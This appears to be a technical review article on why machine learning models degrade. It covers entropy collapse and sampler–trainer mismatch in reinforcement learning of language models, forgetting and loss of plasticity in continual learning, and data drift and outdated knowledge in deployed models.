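The researchers then calculated the ratios in full precision and switched training to FP16, another 16-bit format, which keeps more digits than bfloat16. With DAPO, the 8-billion-weight model's entropy had collapsed on AppWorld, but after these two changes it rose rapidly. Some of the entropy collapse in earlier papers may therefore have been a numerical artifact. The researchers made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Rounding also can't explain every case, since reinforcing tokens that are already likely lowers entropy even in exact arithmetic.

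### Entropy explosion

Too much entropy can be as destructive as too little. Verma's table of contents lists an "entropy-explosion trap" for the second and third versions of the search agent, right after the first version's entropy collapse.

YSS and colleagues studied this failure in November 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on math and on questions that require looking things up in tables and text. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed that low for at least ten steps. In the four combinations of model and task they plotted, runs collapsed after roughly 160 to 600 steps, and entropy rose sharply as the reward began to fall.

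To test whether the rise in entropy helped cause the collapse, the researchers used their formula to choose which tokens to train on. One filter removed updates with a large predicted increase in entropy, and all four runs stayed stable for as long as the researchers followed them. A second filter also removed updates with a large predicted decrease, and all four runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on one math dataset, collapse began at about step 500 without a filter and about step 250 with the second filter.

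This is good evidence that entropy-raising updates help cause the collapse. Training on fewer tokens can't explain the benefit, because the two-sided filter removed even more tokens and made things worse. But the researchers picked settings that were already prone to collapse, and their formula leaves out how an update for one token changes the predictions for others. The experiment also doesn't show where the harmful updates come from, though in some training runs they come from the software.

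### How training-inference mismatch arises

Training systems normally use two programs. The sampler is built to write answers quickly, and the trainer is built to calculate slopes and update the weights. The cycle goes as follows:

1. The sampler writes the answers and records the probability of each token it chose.
2. The trainer runs the same answers through its own copy of the model and calculates the probabilities again.
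3. The trainer updates its weights and sends them to the sampler for the next batch.

The two sets of probabilities should be identical, but the programs often add numbers in different orders, and with limited precision the order can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2.

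Developers often widen the gap to save time. They quantize the sampler, storing its numbers in fewer bits, or let it keep using old weights while the trainer computes new ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, are especially sensitive to this gap. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through, and the error spreads through the later layers.

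In principle, the trainer can correct for the mismatch with an importance ratio:

mismatch ratio = trainer's probability / sampler's probability

Suppose the sampler gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the trainer gives them 50% each. Dividing the trainer's probability by the sampler's gives a ratio of 0.83 for the first token and 1.25 for the second. Multiplying each token's updates by its ratio corrects the mismatch, since 0.6 × 0.83 and 0.4 × 1.25 both come to about 0.5. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps this ratio separate from the update ratio, which compares the trainer's current probabilities with its earlier ones. Ordinary clipping acts on the update ratio, so it can miss the mismatch completely.

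Exact correction can give a single token too much weight. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the trainer gives it 10%, the ratio is 100, so the token counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues measured a mixture-of-experts model in which such cases made their upper bound on the update's error more than twenty times as large as with no correction. Most systems therefore cap the ratio, a method called truncated importance sampling, or ignore tokens whose ratio is too extreme.

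### One bad token in LongCat-Next

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Next*, report a severe mismatch in a model that handles text, images and sound. During reinforcement learning on image questions, some answers contained a token that the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave only about 0.01. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two programs' probabilities differed by about 0.001 on average. The mismatched token was noise that the model should almost never have written, and the text after it became unreliable too.

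Training on these answers made garbled tokens more likely, so the next batch contained more of them. Entropy and mismatch rose together, the gradients surged and the reward fell.

Truncated importance sampling delayed the explosion by only a few steps, partly because each ratio corrects only the choice of one token given the text before it. The bad token's ratio is 0.01 / 0.4, or 0.025, so the correction reduces its influence to almost nothing, and a cap on large ratios doesn't affect it. But later tokens can have ratios close to 1 even though they continue a garbled sentence, so the model still learns from them at nearly full strength.

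Averaging over the whole answer didn't help either, because hundreds of normal tokens hid the bad one. The developers instead used two filters to keep the noisy answers out of training. One discarded any answer in which the two programs' probabilities for even one token differed by more than a set amount. The other discarded answers with unusually high entropy for their batch.

### Whether mismatch alone can cause collapse

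Several things went wrong at once in the LongCat-Next run, so it can't show that mismatch started the trouble. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used sampler, using a basic algorithm that makes one update per batch.

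With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280 and then deteriorated. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on competition math fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and a math score of 0.534. The sampler was the only difference between the runs, so mismatch alone can trigger collapse.

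The sampler and the trainer assigned similar probabilities on average, but these could differ a lot for single tokens. In one example from an 8-billion-weight model, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

The researchers also tested two common ways of handling the old probabilities in GRPO, on a 1.7-billion-weight model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. When the trainer recalculated the old probabilities itself, the reward dropped to about 0.4 within 650 steps, partly recovered and finally collapsed to almost zero. This method leaves the sampler's real probabilities out of the update ratio, which biases the updates. When the trainer used the sampler's recorded probabilities instead, the reward still fell to about 0.4. The ratio was correct, but the slopes still came from the trainer's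 version of the model, so an update that improved that version didn't always improve the sampler's. In a separate check, 17.3% of token probabilities in the sampler moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none under VeXact.

Marek and Ryabinin explain how such small errors build up. Suppose every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the sampler picks two tokens 60% and 40% of the time and the trainer gives them 50% each, the first token is reinforced more often than it should be under the trainer's probabilities. The trainer drifts toward 60/40. The sampler then receives the new weights, adds the same tilt again and favors the first token even more. Training on a fixed set of another model's answers doesn't have this problem, because the target doesn't change. GRPO's comparison within each group reduces the drift but doesn't remove it.

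### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Some remedies act on entropy and others on the mismatch. A KL penalty, one of the older methods, discourages the model from moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from. Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, subtracts the average push that the mismatch would produce even if all rewards were equal.

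| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the update ratio | Large changes when updates reuse old answers | Misses numerical mismatch |
| Raising the upper clip limit | Entropy collapse | Entropy can rise out of control |
| Entropy bonus in the objective | Entropy collapse | Uses much memory, and a fixed strength may not suit the whole run |
| KL penalty | Loss of variety | Limits how much the model can learn |
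| Truncated importance sampling | Tokens with mismatched probabilities | Adds bias and leaves garbled context in place |
| Discarding mismatched answers | Answers with corrupted tokens | Wastes data and needs a well-chosen threshold |
| FP16 instead of bfloat16 | Much of the rounding error | Has a narrower range, so values need careful scaling |
| Identical calculations in both programs | All numerical mismatch | Slows generation and takes much engineering work |
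| Score centering | Drift toward the sampler | Works less well alone when the sampler's weights are old |

Whether clipping prevents collapse depends on the cause. Marek and Ryabinin tested it on a small model whose sampler got new weights only every 64 steps, and training did not collapse. With an 8-bit sampler, training collapsed despite the same clipping. Clipping limits how far the policy moves, but the 8-bit sampler's rounding errors don't come from that movement.

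Adjustable controls seem to work better than fixed ones against entropy collapse. Petrenko and colleagues' method changes the strength of its correction as entropy moves above or below its starting value. It scored higher than plain GRPO and avoids the extra memory that an ordinary entropy bonus requires. Huang and colleagues propose a looser KL penalty that protects variety only among correct answers, which leaves the model freer to stop producing wrong ones.

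Combining methods can work well against mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, capping the token ratios and also rejecting badly mismatched answers came closest to the zero-mismatch run. This is consistent with LongCat-Next, where token-level correction wasn't enough. Yu and colleagues tighten the cap for tokens the model is confident about, and their version had the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

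Mild mismatch may not need correction in a short run. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-weight model with an 8-bit floating-point sampler, training stayed stable over 800 steps and reached 58% training accuracy even without correction. With a much coarser sampler, training accuracy reached 30% with score centering, 12% with truncated importance sampling and less than 5% with every other method. Score centering added less than 1% to the running time.

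Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampler Replay* that training should improve the sampler, because that is the version people will use. Their trainer copies the sampler's internal values while it calculates the slopes. On a box-pushing puzzle with a quantized sampler, a version of this method that also gave less weight to unreliable tokens solved 55.9% of test puzzles after 600 steps, compared with 45.6% for score centering. On a 30-billion-weight model, it only matched score centering and took longer to do so.

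In the same tests, adding truncated importance sampling to score centering slowed learning on several tasks and stopped it on the largest model. Marek and Ryabinin had found that combination best when the sampler's weights were old. The combination may therefore suit a sampler with old weights better than a heavily quantized one.

It remains unclear how much mismatch a long commercial run can tolerate. Marek and Ryabinin cite one team that found 8-bit sampling stable with a simple correction, and a Microsoft team whose runs diverged even though it used 16-bit sampling and tried to keep mismatch low. Marek and Ryabinin suggest that drift builds up with every step, so a small mismatch would do visible damage only in longer runs. Their own experiments used short answers and deliberately severe mismatch, so the results support this explanation only indirectly.

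## Models that lose the ability to learn, or forget

Even when a training run stays stable throughout, the model can lose old skills (catastrophic forgetting) or become less able to learn new ones (loss of plasticity).

Suppose a network learns to tell photos of cats from houses, then trains on stop signs and school buses. If it can no longer tell cats from houses, it has forgotten. Suppose it then trains on thousands more pairs, all about equally hard. If it gets much lower accuracy on the latest pair than on the first, after the same amount of training, it has lost plasticity. A network can have either problem without the other, so a test of old skills won't detect a loss of plasticity.

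### Why new learning damages old knowledge

Models forget because old and new skills share weights. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁ × a + w₂ × b. Both weights are 1 after it learns an old example with a = 1, b = 1 and a correct answer of 2. A new example has a = 1, b = 0 and a correct answer of 3. Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the prediction for the old example goes from 2 to 4.

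Locking w₁ at 1 would protect the old answer, but then the model could never learn the new one. This tension is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Sometimes a model can do both. Here, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would get both examples right, but training on the new example alone never changes w₂, because b = 0 in that example.

Language models also forget, and how much they forget depends on how they are trained. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers written in advance. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, measured as a drop in scores on established benchmarks. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same in Llama and Qwen models. It traced the difference to training on the model's own outputs, rather than to the KL penalty or the way the algorithm calculates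 advantages.

It is less clear whether this protection slows learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, reinforcement learning did at least as well on the new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a 3-billion-weight Qwen model that learned a science question-answering task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but forgot more. Recommender systems, which companies often retrain on recent data, may face a similar trade-off. Preliminary results in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025), which compared three types of algorithm on book data from Goodreads, suggest this possibility.

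### Early evidence of plasticity loss

Psychologists noticed loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known modern demonstration. The 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection give about half a million possible pairs, like the cats and houses above. For each pair, the same network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. It got up to 88% right on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as a network with no hidden layers (a linear network), or worse.

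The researchers tested each network only on its current pair, so forgetting can't explain the decline. They saw a similar pattern with a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk using the PPO algorithm. Even with constant floor friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The robot's own behavior had kept changing its training data, even though its environment stayed the same.

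These were small networks by today's standards, and none of them learned language. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive at the time.

### The multilingual experiment

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran a smaller version of that study at the AI company Zyphra. They trained models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, with 5 billion tokens of each. They then repeated the cycle with fresh text. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or 1.92 trillion tokens.

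At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They recorded its loss on separate Vietnamese text every 95 steps, then discarded the copy and resumed the cycle, so Vietnamese stayed new to the main model. They chose Vietnamese because it is only distantly related to the other eight languages, which limits how much training on those languages helps the model learn it.

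The score is the area under the copy's loss curve (AUC), which is smaller when the loss falls sooner or further. The researchers compared each cycle k with the first:

change in area (%) = 100 × (AUCₖ / AUC₁ − 1)

If the area is 2.70 after the first cycle and 2.73 after a later one, the change is +1.1%, and the model has become slightly worse at learning Vietnamese.

The models had 5 to 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. In the larger ones, the area shrank at first, by about 0.5% for the 53-million-weight model and more than 1.5% for the largest, because training on other languages helped with Vietnamese. Eventually the area began to grow in every model. The researchers reset the optimizer before each language, so leftover optimizer state can't have caused this growth.

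To date the turning point more precisely, they added probes within cycles. However, the language a model had just practiced affected its Vietnamese score. For the 27-million-weight model, the area was about 2% larger after Japanese than after English, which could hide the small effect they were looking for. They therefore probed only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree, and averaged neighboring results. The table shows where the smoothed area was smallest.

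| Weights (millions) | Onset (language tasks) | Tokens seen by then (billions) | Onset from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 138 |

Onset here means the model has stopped getting better at learning Vietnamese. It can still learn the language, and for a long time it may learn it faster than it did after the first cycle. The 27-million-weight model passed its best point at 80 billion tokens but didn't fall behind its first-cycle score until 320 billion.

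The researchers also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. All three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, so plasticity loss doesn't require sudden changes in the data. It developed more slowly, at least in the 27-million-weight model, which took 475 billion tokens to score worse than it had at first.

### Extrapolating to larger models

The formula in the last column is a power law:

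T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Doubling a model's number of weights multiplies the number of tasks before plasticity loss begins by about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that increasing model size delays plasticity loss, with diminishing returns, but can't prevent it.

The table clearly shows the delay, but the diminishing returns are less certain. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, which puts it less than two standard errors below 1, the value at which onset would grow in proportion to size. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well, although it predicted points left out of the fit less accurately. The smaller models also trained with higher learning rates, up to three times the largest model's, and Dohare and colleagues had found that such settings affect when the decline begins.

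The power law predicts onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare these predictions with results from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions. A 7-billion-weight model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

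The match is encouraging but loose, since any onset after 3 trillion tokens would fit the 7-billion-weight result. The two studies may also have measured different things. Springer and colleagues found that adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models did more damage the longer the models had trained. They concluded that long pretraining makes existing knowledge more fragile, which is closer to forgetting than to slow learning.

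Predictions for frontier models are much less certain. For the 375-billion-weight K2-Horizon model, the formula gives about 240 trillion tokens, 16 times what the model trained on. If that is right, plasticity loss isn't yet a concern at this size. But the model is about 1,200 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, so a small error in the exponent changes the prediction enormously. Even for the 7-billion-weight model, tilting the fitted line by one standard error around the middle of the data moves the prediction to anywhere between about 5 and 15 trillion tokens.

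### Suspected causes inside the network

Growing weights are one suspected cause of a network losing its ability to learn. In a network with normalization, doubling all the weights in a layer may leave its output unchanged. A training step of the same size then changes those weights by half as much in relative terms, so the network learns more slowly. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising this relative step size, called the effective learning rate, can restore much of the lost ability to learn. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says large weights may also make the loss surface steeper or push units into ranges where they barely respond.

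In the multilingual experiment, however, the decline didn't correspond to weight size. The 53-million-weight model got better at learning Vietnamese over its first seven cycles while its weights grew, and the 106-million-weight model got worse after the eighth cycle while its weights shrank.

Another possibility is that parts of the network stop contributing. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues called a unit dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of the average for its layer. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-weight model went dormant. But the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity, even though its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

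Attention heads can fail by concentrating on very few tokens or by spreading their attention almost evenly. The researchers called a head collapsed in the first case, if the entropy of its attention was below 10% of the maximum, and lazy in the second, if it was above 90%. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-weight model and less common in the 106-million-weight one. Lazy heads became more common before the decline began in the 106-million-weight model, but only afterwards in the 12-million-weight model.

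These measurements only correlate with the decline, and none explains it in every model. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that several mechanisms may cause it.

The causal evidence is stronger for small image networks. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. With ReLU, a common choice, a negative sum gives an output of zero and a slope of zero, so the unit learns nothing from that input. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) argues that each change of task pushes these sums downward because the output layer is still tuned to the previous task. After many changes, units with ReLU or similar functions pass on little or no training signal.

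Researchers tested whether lost slopes cause plasticity loss by replacing only the slopes used for learning, which left the network's predictions unchanged at the moment of the swap. Giving a network late in training its earlier slopes raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 percentage points. Giving a network early in training the later slopes lowered accuracy by 6 to 68 points. So lost slopes can cause plasticity loss. But this mechanism doesn't explain plasticity loss in networks that share an output layer across all tasks, as language models do. In a small language model, the fixes that worked acted on the shared parts instead.

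### Whether abrupt changes exaggerate the problem

Most experiments on plasticity switch tasks suddenly, which may make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. Liu and Mou (2026) tested this in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, using images of digits whose labels they reassigned at random for each task. With sudden switches, a small network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. They then changed the labels gradually, fading each old label into an even spread over all the digits and then into the new label. With steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, apart from a minor decline after task 35. Steps of 50% helped much less.

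They got a similar result when they trained a small language model on a series of letter ciphers, gradually replacing examples of the old cipher with examples of the new one. Some old data stays in training for a while, so part of the benefit may come from rehearsal.

Abrupt switching therefore seems to inflate the effect, and results from randomly relabeled images are a poor guide to how quickly a deployed system would deteriorate. But abrupt switching can't be the whole explanation, because the multilingual models also lost plasticity on a constant mixture. Real changes can also be sudden, such as when a factory introduces a new product.

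### Replay, resets and regularization

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, mainly to protect old knowledge. In the two-weight model, training on both examples together leads to weights of 3 and −1, which give the correct output for both. The main drawback is having to store the old data and train on it again, which takes computing power.

Regularization adds a penalty on the weights, and what it protects depends on where the penalty pulls them. To protect old knowledge, the penalty can pull weights back toward their values after the previous task:

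total loss = loss on new data + λ × (new weight − old weight)²

In the two-weight example, with squared error as the loss and λ = 1, w₁ settles at 2, and the model is off by 1 on both examples. A larger λ reduces the error on the old example but increases it on the new one. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes changes more heavily for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks.

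L2 regularization pulls weights toward zero instead, which stops them from growing and can preserve plasticity. It kept Dohare and colleagues' image network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But in Liu and Mou's tests with random labels, it worked for a larger image network, while a smaller one declined as quickly as it did without regularization. The multilingual models also lost plasticity despite using weight decay, a similar method, at the common strength of 0.1. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) as evidence that stronger decay helps language models adapt, even though it leaves them with a higher loss after pretraining.

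Resetting units preserves the ability to learn by giving the network fresh parts. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score for each unit:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |unit's output| × sum of |its outgoing weights|

The lowest-scoring units contribute least to the next layer. Occasionally, the algorithm resets one of them by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that it doesn't affect existing predictions until it has learned something. The algorithm then waits at least a set number of updates before resetting that unit again. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. These resets eliminated the loss of plasticity in an image network that learned 100 categories, five at a time. Without them, the network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch.

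Resetting inactive units may suit language models less well. In Liu and Mou's tests, ReDo, another method of this kind, helped moderately on images but did poorly on language. They suggest this is probably because language models use smoother activation functions, so few units become completely inactive. Shrink and Perturb, which reduces all weights slightly and adds random noise, worked well on their language tasks but gave erratic results on images.

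### Systems that keep learning after release

Deployed language models were still largely static in October 2026, according to Google Research's *The sleep framework*, but Cursor's coding models are an exception. Cursor compared versions of its Composer 1.5 model by giving them to different users. Jackson and colleagues report that after real-time training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

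Cursor trains its autocomplete model, Tab, in a similar way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer unwanted suggestions.

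These figures show that frequent updates can improve a product, but they don't measure plasticity. Measuring it would require comparing how quickly a much-updated model and a fresh one learn the same new material. Cursor's checks before each release can catch forgetting, but only in the skills they test.

Forgetting costs factories money because old products stay in production alongside new ones. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations. The machines produce too much data to keep all of it, so full retraining is impractical. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Twenty-five configurations are probably too few to reveal a slow loss of plasticity.

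*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental Google system designed to protect both old knowledge and the ability to learn. The system divides a model into parts that update at different speeds. During a "sleep" phase, it activates new weights in a slower part and trains them to reproduce what a faster part has learned. The older weights in the slower part stay stable, while the new ones provide room to learn. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model practices on text it has generated. The researchers report that sleep helped on tests of continual learning and of absorbing new facts.

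## When the world changes and the model does not

A model's performance can decline even when its weights are frozen. The model can't forget anything or lose plasticity, but its inputs may change, and so may the correct answers.

### Which part of the data changes

Let x be what the model sees, such as a patient's record, and y the correct answer, such as whether the patient is ill. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs. It can be written as a product in two ways:

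P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y for a given input x. The three standard types of drift differ in which factor changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y \| x) | A bird-identification app trained on summer photos gets photos of birds in snow. A robin is still a robin. |
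| Label shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x \| y) | More people have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms. |
| Concept drift | P(y \| x), the right answer for a given input | Possibly P(x) | The same house sells for more than it did ten years ago. |

The types of shift overlap. Label shift also changes P(y | x). For example, a cough is stronger evidence of flu in flu season. Real events often change several factors at once. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals replacing one system of diagnosis codes with another. The new codes change what patients' records look like and can change which patients count as having the outcome.

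### How a good test produces more false alarms

Suppose a test flags 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). A clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, first when 10% are ill and later when only 2% are.

| | 100 patients ill | 20 patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |

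The test distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones as well as before, so its AUROC is the same. But doctors now see about six false alarms for every correct alarm, up from about one.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model to predict suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports how many flagged patients staff would need to screen to find one true case. The monthly figure was typically 19 in the first year, then jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the hospital started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the figure was only 22.

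Label shift also makes the model's probabilities wrong. If the test shows a 47% chance of illness with every alarm, it overstates the risk once the true chance is 14%. The test is no longer calibrated, which means its predicted probabilities no longer match how often the outcome occurs.

### How quickly frozen models decay

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early broad survey of the problem. It paired four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and stock prices. The researchers trained each model on one year of data, tested it at randomly chosen later dates and divided the later error by the error at training time. Performance deteriorated over time in 91% of the 128 pairs, sometimes gradually and sometimes suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year before its error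 rose sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes and concluded that drift alone can't explain the decay. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a frozen model always computes the same function, so its error can rise systematically only if the cases or the correct answers change. But the comparison does show that the same change harms some models much more than others, so monitoring the data alone won't reveal which models are getting worse.

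Accuracy on old records can also overstate accuracy in service. In *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), Stanford researchers trained 12 models on hospital records from 2015 to 2021 to predict whether a laboratory test would come back abnormal. They ran the models on live records for five weeks in early 2023 without showing doctors the predictions. All 12 models had a lower AUROC on the live records than on old test data, with an average drop of about 0.05. AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium but only from 0.80 to 0.79 for calcium.

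Drift may explain only part of this drop. Corbin and colleagues point out that the old records may have included information that was not yet available when a prediction had to be made, and that the live system may have matched its data imperfectly to the training data. Either problem would have lowered accuracy from the first day, before any drift could occur.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed six years of records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, covering 409,307 emergency visits. Their model estimated each child's probability of admission, and adding up a day's probabilities gave a forecast of the beds needed. With frozen weights, the average daily error rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital admitted about 38 children a day. AUROC, which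 measures how well the model ranks children by likelihood of admission, fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. The frozen model could still rank the children fairly well but increasingly underestimated how many would need a bed, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC could have missed most of the problem.

Decay can be much faster where people's behavior or working practices change quickly. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) used a classifier to predict engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks, and quarterly retraining recovered much of the loss.

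*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* found an even larger change after the center reorganized its staff. Models trained on basic call data from before the change scored between 0.32 and 0.38 afterwards. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the old patterns had partly reversed, and the models tended to give higher risks to callers who stayed on the line. Adding operational data about the center raised one old model's score to 0.715, so some of the apparent concept drift may have come from a missing input. If staffing affects how long callers wait, calls with the same basic data can have different outcomes, and a model without staffing data cannot account for the difference.

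### Outdated facts in language models

For a language model, concept drift often means that the correct answer to the same question changes. Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on March 1, 2026, so a model trained on earlier text will probably name his predecessor, Alex Chriss, as chief executive.

Web search makes up for much of a model's outdated knowledge. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly. With search, it answered 91.8% correctly, and the study's seven model setups ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%, excluding questions they declined to answer.

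The remaining errors can look convincing. When the researchers asked Luna to check the claim that Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Across the seven setups, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model read only the previews in the search results, compared with 1.3% when it opened and cited a page. Weaker models also tended to open fewer pages, which may explain part of this gap. Stronger evidence comes from a direct test, in which Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

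Even when given the right page, a model can fall back on what it learned in training. Walters and colleagues looked inside a smaller model, Qwen3-8b, as it named the current clubs of soccer players who had changed teams. When it failed, the new club ranked above the old one partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last layers.

Search helps less with questions that require combining several sources. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions about fast-changing facts. The best, GPT-5.4, improved from 48.6% to 70.1% with search. To find out why the two best systems still failed, the researchers reran them first with only the pages needed for the answer, then with the other pages put back. The most common problem was distraction, in which a model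 answered correctly from the essential pages alone but incorrectly when conflicting pages were present.

Trusting the newest page would not solve this, because a recent page may answer a slightly different question, such as one about a US record when the user asked about the world record. Some of the test's reference answers were also out of date. Of the mistakes Hu and colleagues found in them, 76% were answers that had been correct when written.

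### Changed software libraries

Programmers rely on libraries, collections of ready-made code that change with each release. A model that learned an older release may call a function that no longer exists or give the wrong inputs to one that has changed.

Google's models had this problem with Google's own software. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) reports results on 117 programming tasks that used the Gemini software kits. A model failed a task if it used an old kit. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 28%. The developers then gave the models a "skill", a short set of current instructions with links to the documentation. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The scores measure whether the models used current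 software, not whether the programs worked.

The instructions can also become outdated. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update skills by hand, so old copies could eventually do more harm than good. Google has since added a tool that connects coding agents to its live documentation.

Many projects deliberately stay on older releases, so the newest version isn't always the right one. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tool access on many versions of three popular Python libraries. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on functions that had stayed the same and 86.1 on functions that had changed. Describing the required function improved the models' choice of function by 10 to 20 points, but stating which library version the project used made no measurable difference.

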